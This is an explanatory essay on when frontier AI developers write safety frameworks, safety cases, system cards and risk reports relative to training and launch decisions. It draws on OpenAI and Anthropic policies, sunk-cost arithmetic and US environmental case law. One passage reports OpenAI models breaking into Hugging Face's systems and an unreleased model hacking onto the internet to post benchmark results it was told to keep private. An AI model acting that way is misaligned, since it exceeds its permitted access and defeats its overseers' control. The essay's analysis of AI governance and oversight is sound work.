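# Whether AI safety and risk plans are written before or after the decisions they concern

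## Which documents and which decisions are at issue?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The few companies that build such models publish rules for testing them, compile the test results, argue in writing that a model is safe enough to use, and issue a public report when the model comes out. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) says that evaluations should inform better decisions about training, securing and deploying models. A document can do that only if somebody with the power to decide reads it while the decision is still open. If it arrives later, it can explain the decision but not shape it. Outsiders see little of the order in which these companies write their safety documents and make the decisions they concern.

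The safety framework ought to exist before any particular model does. It sets out a developer's standing rules on which capabilities to test for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

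### From buying chips to updating a released model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A finer division helps here because money, training and use involve different decisions.

Developing a new model starts with executives and the board committing money to chips, data centres and electricity, before there is any model to test. None of the nine elements that METR found across the frameworks concerns this spending. The framework can still inform the decision, because executives and the board can use it to work out what security and safeguards a more capable model will need, and therefore part of the cost.

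The next decisions concern pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Research leaders decide how big the run will be, what data goes into it and when it starts. An evaluation plan should help them by setting out which tests the staff will run, on which checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and what scores will count as a warning. Choosing those scores early matters because a team that has already seen a bad result can usually find a reason to discount it. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), provides for scores of this kind in its automated tests and calls them "indicative thresholds". Its rule on testing during development is looser. OpenAI commits to picking a checkpoint to assess during development if its forecasts and threat models justify it, so somebody has to expect the danger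 first.

After pre-training, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding it for completing tasks. The developer must decide whether to start, continue or enlarge each RL run, and in 2026 stopping became a real option. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI did this because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, and because preliminary evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest level of cyberattack capability.

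The document meant for this stage is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe in a specified setting. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as an airline's. The order of steps is the interesting part, and 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, sets it out:

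1. The training team completes the safety case.
2. Another staff member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

That is a gate, a rule that work may not move to the next stage until it passes a named review. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

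Internal deployment is use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any release. Once a model reaches this stage at OpenAI, staff can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that involved only models the public could not use: the break-in at Hugging Face, and a case in which an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way onto the internet and posted benchmark results it had been told to keep private. So the decision to let staff use a model, and with what access, deserves its own assessment.

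It is less settled which document informs that decision than which one informs a release. The Preparedness Framework covers agents used only by staff if they are a substantial advance in capability. A risk report, which is a developer's overall assessment of the risk from its models and safeguards, can also inform the decision. It may cover several models at once, including unreleased ones.

A developer has to decide whether to release a model to people outside the company and, if so, to whom, with what safeguards and on what day. OpenAI's process for this decision uses two internal documents. Staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from several departments, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper study if it is unsure. The second document, the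 Safeguards Report, describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can delay a release over safety concerns, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported when OpenAI gave it that power.

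The public sees the system card, which some developers call a model card and which reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It does not see either internal report. Much of the argument about timing comes from confusing the internal reports with the system card. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safeguards Reports guide deployment decisions, while the company publishes its findings "with each frontier model release". The date of a system card therefore does not show whether the internal assessment was on time.

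A second rulebook is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company's practices fit the law in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It provides for a further document, a Safety and Security Model Report on each model in its scope. Details from the assessments also go into the system card or other reporting at launch.

Developers continue to make decisions after release, when they train a model further, connect it to new tools or open it to new customers. The Preparedness Framework calls for a new assessment if the old reports no longer fit after a large change in the conditions of use, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI updates the Model Report for a model subject to EU law when it has reasonable grounds to believe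 that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It will not consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is less than a month away.

### Four dates

Whether a developer wrote its safety report before it launched a model depends on which dates are compared. Testing ends on one day, the company finishes the internal document on another, decides whether to launch on a third, and releases the public version of the document on a fourth.

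In a hypothetical case, a developer's executives decide on 5 February 2027 to launch a model on 26 March. They book the event, tell their largest customers and reserve the servers. Safety testing ends on 12 March, and the safety staff finish their internal report on 17 March. The model and its system card come out together on 26 March, so the publication lag, the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its safety report, is zero. The card may be long, candid and correct, but the executives set the launch date five weeks before testing ended, so they had not read the final results when they made the decision.

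Now change one date. The executives wait, read the internal report, and fix the launch on 19 March.

| Event | Launch fixed early | Launch fixed late |
|---|---|---|
| Executives fix the launch | 5 February | 19 March |
| Testing ends | 12 March | 12 March |
| Internal report final | 17 March | 17 March |
| Model released and system card published | 26 March | 26 March |

The card is identical in both columns. It could have shaped the decision if the launch was fixed late, but it almost certainly did not shape the choice of date if the launch was fixed early. A customer or journalist who reads the card on 26 March cannot tell which happened.

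Real cases can be less clear than this example. If the executives had committed to the launch in February, a safety committee might still have met on 19 March, reviewed the report and signed its approval, and the minutes would then record a decision made after the evidence was in. The relevant date is the commitment point, after which stopping or changing a plan becomes much harder, and in that version it fell in February. An assessment that arrives after this point has much less influence, though perhaps still some. A frightening result on 10 March could still have stopped the launch, although this would have meant some embarrassment and some angry customers. The executives might also have seen early results from an older checkpoint before they met in February. The dates can show that a report could have influenced a decision, and sometimes that it couldn't have, but a late decision doesn't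 prove that anybody took the report seriously.

The date when testing ends can also be unclear. Testers may finish on time but have examined a checkpoint that differs slightly from the version the company releases.

Of the four dates, only the publication date is normally public. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. These records are internal, but employees may request a summary. OpenAI's list of information for public release covers the scope of testing, the capability evaluations, the reasoning behind the deployment decision and any other decisive context, but not dates. Outside critics often argue about whether a system card was late because lateness is the one thing they can measure, but it is a poor guide to the order of the other three dates.

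### Informing, constraining, ratifying, recording

A document informs a decision when the people deciding have read it and can still choose differently, even if it doesn't change what they choose. For example, if a report contains reassuring test results and the executives read it in time, it has informed the release even though the release goes ahead as planned. Influence is narrower, because it requires that the decision would have been different without the document.

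A document constrains a decision when it removes options in advance. The clearest example in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the rule that if a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. A model would qualify if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI wrote the rule in April 2025, before it had any such model. But the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI can also replace the framework altogether. In August 2026, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses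 Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way as the company's models approached or crossed the thresholds.

A document ratifies a decision when it approves or justifies one that was already settled. This isn't necessarily dishonest, and the writers may believe everything in the document. But the same text can either ratify a decision or inform it. For example, the Frontier Governance Framework has OpenAI document why a model's risks are acceptable. A team could write that justification a month before the company commits to a launch or a week after, and most of the sentences would be the same.

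Finally, a document can record a decision for people who were not present when it was made. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards for formal risk management, in which the stages are planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Recording and reporting accompany all of these stages rather than coming last.

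These roles depend on the decision being considered, and one document can have several. A system card published on launch day may only record the launch, but the developer can use it as evidence when making decisions about its next model, and a hospital choosing between two products can read it before signing a contract. Describing a card as after-the-fact documentation is therefore incomplete without specifying which decision it followed.

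Written records are therefore useful even when they don't change the launch, partly because they help people hold the developer accountable. OpenAI's written justification has to include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, so if one of them occurs, anyone with access to the document can ask why the model is still running. Employees who suspect that the company has broken its own rules also need something to compare its conduct with. Records also help developers learn from failures. The September guidelines, as 卜 reports, would have OpenAI keep tamper-proof logs of what its agents do in RL training, evaluation and internal deployment, so that investigators can trace an incident to its source.

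Users of AI systems also make decisions based on these documents. Model cards date from 2018 and began as short explanations of what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) says that an organisation adopting an AI system can learn from the longer system card which uses are out of scope, how the system performed in tests and where its known weaknesses lie. It also criticises developers for following no common format, which makes products hard to compare. A bank that learns from a card that a system is unreliable on some topic can still have a person check those answers before anyone acts on them. The bank only needs the card before it starts using the system, even if the card came too late to affect the launch.

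## When is a safety assessment too late to change the decision?

A safety assessment is too late once no plausible finding would change the decision. The people in charge may still read it carefully, but spending, contracts and public promises change which choice is sensible, so a finding that would have stopped a project in January may not stop it in June.

Suppose a training run costs $500 million and the developer expects the finished model to earn $900 million. Before the run, the expected profit is $400 million, so the developer should cancel if it expects the model to do more than $400 million of harm. After the run, the $500 million is gone whether or not the model is released, so withholding the model makes sense only if the expected harm is above the $900 million of revenue the developer would give up. If the safety staff estimate the harm at $600 million, executives should cancel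 the run if they see the estimate beforehand but release the model if they see it afterward.

Nobody in this example reasons badly. Releasing the model leaves everyone $200 million worse off than if the run had never happened, but cancelling it at that stage would leave them $500 million worse off. The bar for cancelling rises gradually from $400 million to $900 million, by one dollar for each dollar the developer spends.

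| Spent so far | Expected harm that justifies stopping | What to do with an estimate of $600m |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | above $400m | stop |
| $100m | above $500m | stop |
| $200m | above $600m | no difference either way |
| $300m | above $700m | continue |
| $500m | above $900m | continue |

So the commitment point for this finding comes when the developer has spent $200 million, well before the run ends. A more alarming finding would have a later commitment point.

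The same numbers can be used to calculate how much an early report is worth. Suppose that before any assessment, the developer thinks the model is equally likely to do $600 million of harm or none. The average harm is $300 million, so without further information the developer goes ahead and expects to gain $100 million. If a perfectly accurate report arrives before the run, the developer cancels in the bad case and gains $400 million in the good one, for an average gain of $200 million. The early report is therefore worth $100 million. After the run, the developer would release the model in either case, so the same report is worth nothing for this decision.

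All of this assumes that the developer counts the whole harm as its own loss. If it expects to bear only a third of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it treats a $600 million estimate as a $200 million loss and goes ahead even if the report is early.

### Compute contracts, launch dates and open weights

Money counts as spent once the developer can no longer avoid paying it. If the developer signs a non-cancellable $500 million computing contract a year before training, the bar is already $900 million on the first day of the run. But if another project could use the same chips to earn $300 million, stopping the run would recover that much, and the bar would drop to $600 million. A large compute contract therefore commits a developer to using a lot of computing, but only sometimes to training a particular model.

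An announced launch date matters mostly because it makes delay expensive. Suppose that moving a launch by two weeks would cost $50 million in lost sales and broken promises. That cost would hardly affect the response to a finding bad enough to cancel a $900 million product. But it would matter for an odd test result that two more weeks of work would probably resolve. If the expected benefit of resolving it is $30 million, the delay isn't worth it. Announced dates therefore discourage small repairs the most, and those are the changes a safety team is most likely to ask for.

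Releasing open weights is the hardest of these decisions to undo. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off. Suppose the $600 million of harm would be spread evenly over a year, and the developer discovers the problem after two months. Withdrawing the model at once would prevent the remaining $500 million. If the developer has published the weights, it can take down the download page, but people who already have copies can keep using them and pass them on. An assessment meant to inform the decision to publish therefore has to be finished beforehand, however little the model cost to train. A later finding may still help others defend themselves, and it can inform the next release.

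### Do people also throw good money after bad?

Real executives may be worse than the ones in the example. "Escalation of commitment" is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested this with 240 business students playing a company executive. Some students chose which of the company's two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million of extra development money, while others learned that someone else had chosen. They then saw five more years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

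Students who had made the first choice gave that division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) if they saw the choice fail, and 46.0% (about $9 million) if they saw it succeed. The pattern was weaker among students who had not made the choice.

The result is famous but has not held up well. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) pointed out that Staw's students didn't have enough information to tell which division was the better investment, so their choices couldn't be called wrong. It also reported seven comparisons with 365 students, using Staw's case but changing the spending to advertising or product design. On average, the students put 54% of the new money back into a choice that had done badly and 55% into one that had done well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used Staw's original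 text with another 365 people in Poland and found that they simply gave more to whichever division looked more promising. However, the study left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing, which may matter if the effect comes from wanting to defend oneself. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

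There is better evidence that some people cling to things they have worked for. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people earn a lottery by working at a task. When they were then offered a plainly better lottery in exchange, 23% kept the worse one. People's tendency to overvalue what they own explained only about a third of the effect.

None of these participants was running a laboratory with thousands of staff and a launch in three weeks, and it is hard to say whether that setting would make the bias stronger or weaker. The case for early assessment holds either way, because the bias would add to a problem that exists without it. In the $500 million example, the executives ignore past spending, as standard economics recommends, and still release a model that they should never have trained.

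### How American courts decide that a review came too late

US courts have dealt with this question for half a century under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects they build, fund or approve. An agency that is unsure whether the effects will be significant writes a short environmental assessment, then either prepares a full environmental impact statement or ends the study with a finding of no significant impact. NEPA allows agencies to go ahead with harmful projects, so it can only work if officials read the study while they are still free to choose. Courts have asked whether the agency made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources" before finishing the study.

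The clearest example is a US government decision about whaling. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington state, gave up whaling in the 1920s and in 1995 asked the federal government to help them resume it, which required a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to request the quota and help manage the hunt, before it had studied the environmental effects. It promised a study only in July 1997, after a lawyer for two animal-protection groups complained, and a draft assessment followed 28 days later. NOAA signed a second agreement with the tribe on 13 October and published the final assessment, with a finding of no significant impact, on 17 October. The Commission's meeting began the next day.

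In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, ruled that the assessment came too late. It placed the "point of commitment" in March 1996, when NOAA signed the first agreement. A finding of serious environmental harm after that date might have put NOAA in breach of contract, and the judges thought it "highly likely" that this risk had slanted the assessment. NOAA could have avoided the problem by making its promise conditional on the outcome of the assessment. The court added that an agency may favour one option before it starts an assessment, as long as it does not bind itself to that option.

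The judges worried that if they ordered a new assessment, officials who had already promised the tribe a hunt would write the same one again. They ordered it anyway, suspended the agreement, and said that if the case returned to court, the government would have to prove that it had done the new assessment objectively.

One of the three judges, Andrew Kleinfeld, dissented on grounds that apply well beyond whaling. He noted that the majority had found nothing wrong with the assessment. "All the majority shows is that the agency knew the answer it wanted," he wrote, and agencies nearly always know the answer they want. If courts punished officials for putting a preference in writing, he argued, officials would stop doing so and choose assessors they could rely on to agree. He also denied that NOAA had made an irreversible commitment, because the Commission might well have refused the quota,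 and even after it agreed, nobody could hunt until the government issued further rules. On his view, an assessment is in time if the agency finishes it while at least one real approval is still needed.

Kleinfeld was right that the government could still have said no, but the majority was also right that saying no had become harder. Both can be right because commitment comes in degrees, as in the table above, while a court has to pick a date. The majority's best precedent was *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), an earlier Ninth Circuit case in which the Forest Service wanted to build a logging road first and assess the timber sales later. The court refused to allow this because, once the road existed, the sales would look worthwhile even if the road and sales together would not have been.

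### A finding promised by contract

The Tenth Circuit's *Davis v. Mineta* (2002) was an easier case because an engineering firm had promised the conclusion of its study before doing it. Local and state authorities in Utah wanted a five-lane highway through a park, and the city of Sandy hired the firm, Horrocks, to draft the environmental assessment. The contract required Horrocks to distribute the assessment by 25 October 1999 and to have a finding of no significant impact signed and distributed by 25 February 2000.

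The federal highway agency was not a party to that contract, but the court held it responsible because its officials had been involved throughout and had not checked the work properly. They knew that the firm had prepared the finding before the public commented on the revised assessment, and asked only that it be removed from the public version. A law firm hired to help with the replies to comments had warned that the assessment seriously considered just two options, the highway as proposed and no highway. Agency officials received the criticisms early enough to act on them and agreed with many, but did not fix the problems.

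The state's project manager argued that stopping would bring heavy financial penalties. The court answered that many of these costs looked self-inflicted, since the state bodies had signed contracts on the assumption that the review would be a formality. This reasoning addresses the $500 million problem directly. If a court disregards money that a sponsor committed too early, it moves the bar for stopping part of the way back towards $400 million and removes some of the incentive to sign early. The judges could do this more easily because construction had not begun.

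### The case for a high bar

Eight years later, the same court explained the limits of its position in a case about captive-bred falcons. The US Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to release the birds in New Mexico under a rule that gave them weaker legal protection. An environmental group, Forest Guardians, said the agency had settled on the rule in advance because the private fund that bred the falcons would not supply them otherwise. An agency biologist had called the rule "a done deal" in an e-mail.

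The Tenth Circuit ruled for the agency in *Forest Guardians v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2010). It held that an agency prejudges a study only if it irreversibly and irretrievably commits itself to a plan that depends on the study coming out a certain way. Planning for a result, hoping for it or negotiating on the assumption that it will happen is not enough. The biologist's e-mails did not show such a commitment because he had no power to bind the agency. The grant agreement with the fund did not show one either, because it allowed for more money if the agency adopted the rule and left the fund with research and breeding to do if the agency did not. The agency had also held two rounds of public comment and compared five options.

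There are good reasons for a high bar. People who propose a project have usually thought about it and come to like it, and discussions suffer if nobody in an organisation may voice a view before the final report. A low bar would also let opponents delay almost any project by finding an enthusiastic e-mail. But the high bar means that the test catches only extreme cases. Officials can put so much money, effort and reputation into a plan that no realistic finding would change it, without ever signing anything irrevocable. The test may miss even more in the Ninth Circuit, which, as the judges in the falcon case noted, said in 2008 that its cases had focused on commitments of natural resources, "not necessarily the agency's financial resources".

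The courts also disagree about where to look for evidence. In 2005 the Fourth Circuit declined to read internal Navy e-mails and said that judges should generally stick to the impact statement. It reasoned that an agency that is only rationalising a decision will produce a thin study, and that searching for hidden motives would discourage frank discussion. The judges in the falcon case rejected this, because an agency can write a respectable study of a decision it has already made. NOAA's whaling assessment had no obvious flaw, and the court found the problem only when it compared the assessment's date with the contract's. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the falcon panel, agreed with the result but thought it unnecessary to settle the question, since the challenge would fail either way.

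Two other cases discussed by the judges in the falcon case help show when a review comes too late. In one, the US Air Force signed agreements with the German Defence Ministry before an environmental review was complete, which was lawful because the agreements would take effect only after the review. In the other, a senior Interior Department official announced at a press conference, before the review was finished, that the government was firmly committed to banning snowmobiles from Yellowstone National Park. A court concluded that after such statements the agency could hardly have issued any other rule.

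### What changed in 2025

The Supreme Court has since told judges to interfere less. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned the federal Surface Transportation Board's approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the Board for saying too little about the effects of other projects upstream and downstream of the railway. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 on 29 May 2025. The justices held that the lower court had shown the Board too little deference and that the Board need not study projects separate in time and place from the railway, according to ELR's case digest, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Judges should now accept an agency's choices about scope, alternatives and detail if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness", a phrase quoted in Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously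 Limits Judicial Review*. The Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as Orrick's *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction* (2025) reports.

The dispute was about the breadth of the study, not its date, so the rule against deciding first and studying later was not at stake. But challengers often win by showing faults in both timing and content, as in *Davis*, and faults in content are now harder to prove. The change to remedies may matter more. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court that orders more analysis need not always cancel the approval while the agency does it. If building continues during that time, the sponsor keeps spending and stopping becomes harder to justify, so even an excellent new study could come too late to change the decision.

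Court cases are also a poor guide to how often environmental studies change decisions. If a sponsor moves a road after reading a draft study, nobody has a reason to sue, so most of the studies that succeeded don't appear in law reports.

### Reasons written afterwards

A second American rule about timing is that courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers keep the full benefit of shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission relied on earlier court decisions that, in the Supreme Court's view, did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers then offered better arguments, which the Court would not consider.

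The Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result for new reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. So the rule still lets an agency do what it originally wanted, but the agency has to decide again and openly give the new reasons as its own.

The Court applied the rule to a much larger decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In September 2017 the acting head of the department ended DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country illegally as children. After a judge found her explanation inadequate, her successor wrote a fuller memorandum in June 2018. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court refused to rely on the new reasons in it, because the successor had chosen to defend the old decision when she could have made a new one with new reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh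 objected that the rule exists to stop lawyers inventing arguments in court, not to exclude an explanation signed by the head of the department. The majority answered that an agency which may add reasons later has less need to think of them beforehand, and that the people affected would have to argue against reasons that kept changing.

If the rule applied to an AI developer, a launch would be judged only on the safety reasons the company's executives had on the day they committed to it. A system card written the following week could explain those reasons more fully but could not add new ones.

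### How far this carries over to AI

Much of the courts' approach also applies to AI developers. A developer's safety staff, like an agency's, usually work for the organisation that wants the project to go ahead, but the courts don't require them to be neutral. They ask whether somebody could still have said no. A company can also use the remedy that the whaling judges suggested, by buying computing under a contract with a right to cancel or by announcing a launch as subject to a safety review. Suppliers will charge for a right to cancel. With the numbers above as a guide, a right to cancel without penalty is worth up to $100 million if an accurate report will arrive only after the developer has signed the compute contract.

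The developers' own rules go further than NEPA in one respect, since NEPA never requires anyone to abandon a project. OpenAI's rule on halting development at the "Critical" level limits what the company can decide, for as long as it keeps the rule.

The largest difference between federal agencies and AI companies is that companies have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions. Agencies have to compile a record of theirs, and outsiders can sue over it. Even then, getting the documents is hard. In *Metcalf*, the whaling case, the government handed over 172 documents, 17 of them partly blacked out, and the challengers learned of others only through a freedom-of-information request. Nobody can use such a request to get an AI developer's e-mails and contracts, so outsiders can rarely make the comparison of dates that decided *Metcalf*.

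Delay is also a bigger problem for an AI developer than it was for the tribe in the whaling case. The judges could say that a tribe which had not hunted for seventy years could tolerate a short delay. A developer with a rival a month behind will not think it can wait, and its executives may believe that waiting would only mean losing the market to a less careful company.

Finally, engineers can survey a highway's route before anyone builds it, but a model's abilities are partly unknown until after training. An assessment written before the training run is therefore a forecast, which can be wrong. The developer in the earlier example thinks $600 million of harm and no harm are equally likely. If its forecasters are right 80% of the time, whether or not the harm would occur, a warning raises the expected harm to $480 million. That is above the $400 million bar, so the developer cancels. An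 all-clear lowers the expected harm to $120 million, and the developer goes ahead. The forecast is worth $40 million, compared with $100 million for perfect knowledge. If the forecasters are right less than two-thirds of the time, the expected harm stays below $400 million even after a warning, so the developer goes ahead whatever they forecast.

Testing a partly trained model may be more valuable than forecasting before training. Suppose the developer spends $100 million, pauses, and runs a perfectly accurate test. In the bad case it stops and loses the $100 million, and in the good case it finishes and gains $400 million. This test is worth $50 million, a little more than the 80% forecast. If the developer waits until it has spent $200 million, the test is worth nothing, however accurate it is. A safety case written before training and a test on an early checkpoint are therefore partial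 substitutes, and a developer unsure of its forecasts has reason to plan for both. Some dangerous abilities may also appear only near the end of training, when a test comes too late to justify stopping the run but may still change who gets access to the model and with what safeguards.

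## What do developers promise to finish first, and do the promises survive when a model gets close?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and METR counts four more that joined later. The signatories agreed to assess their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted twelve frameworks.

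There is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and each company chose its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had all promised in Seoul not to develop a model they could not make safe enough, but theirs are the four frameworks without conditions for halting development.

### What has to exist before each step

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy has also changed the most. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years.

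| Version | Effective | Main changes to what comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safeguards before training or release; a promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A written argument in place of fixed tests; up to six months between assessments, instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level first; new capability thresholds |
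| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Weaker security requirements against insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No more pledge to pause; regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still pause if it wants to |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for an oversight trust to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
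| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | A revised threshold for automated AI research; risk reports may leave out the last 30 days |

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards to be ready before the models that needed them. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each applying to models above a certain capability. ASL-3, for example, applied to models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

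A rule like this works only if the developer notices that a model has reached the next level. The 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. Version 2.0 replaced them with a requirement to argue, for each model, that the model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new dangers, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Those reasons are plausible, but the change removed the protection of choosing the tests in advance.

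Version 3.4 requires much less to be ready at any particular moment. The main document is now a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report describes the company's models as they stood on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. If a report describes the models as of 1 January and comes out on 31 January, a model released on 2 January might not appear in a risk report until 31 July.

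The policy makes two exceptions for more dangerous models. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model. If it concludes that a model its staff are already using could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of runaway AI research, it has 30 days to publish one. The policy does not require a published assessment before staff start using a model, although the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review before internal deployment. If Anthropic starts using an important model internally between two reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable. That discussion is useful for accountability, but the policy deliberately places it after the decision.

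Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and decide what follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to hold it to account. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would be dangerous anyway. Any outside reviewers get the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic intends to move the outside review ahead of the board's, but hasn't made this a rule.

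The Responsible Scaling Officer also checks major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. This could matter more than the timing of the reports, because a contract can commit a developer to a release before anyone has tested the model.

OpenAI's framework sets its deadlines by capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". The full text, as METR quotes it, adds that a High model needs appropriate security controls while OpenAI is still developing it. These duties apply once OpenAI judges that a model has reached the level, which normally means it has a model to test, so they don't have to delay anything before training starts.

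The standard is also loose. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, complained that the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI has to be, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The post still considered the new framework clearly better than the old one, partly because it covered the risk that a model used only by staff might pursue goals of its own.

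Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover misuse, automated AI research and models that act against their developers' intentions. METR found that the framework contains conditions for halting development and release, and sets out when tests should take place. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. The promise is worded firmly, but Meta itself decides whether the risk can be reduced, and the promise applies to a model that already exists.

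xAI's framework is closer to advice. It lists thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize". METR found conditions for halting a release in it, but no schedule for evaluations.

### Claude Opus 4

The best-documented test of a promise to finish safety planning first came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In 2023 the company had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the promise covered ASL-4's capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", both of which Anthropic was to have before it trained an ASL-3 model. The aim was to choose the tests for the next level of risk before anyone had a product that might fail them.

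Anthropic started preparing for ASL-3 well ahead of time. It published its plans for the safeguards in October 2024, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The plans included limits on who could use a model without the standard protections, automatic filters for questions and answers about weapons, and quick responses when somebody found a way around the filters.

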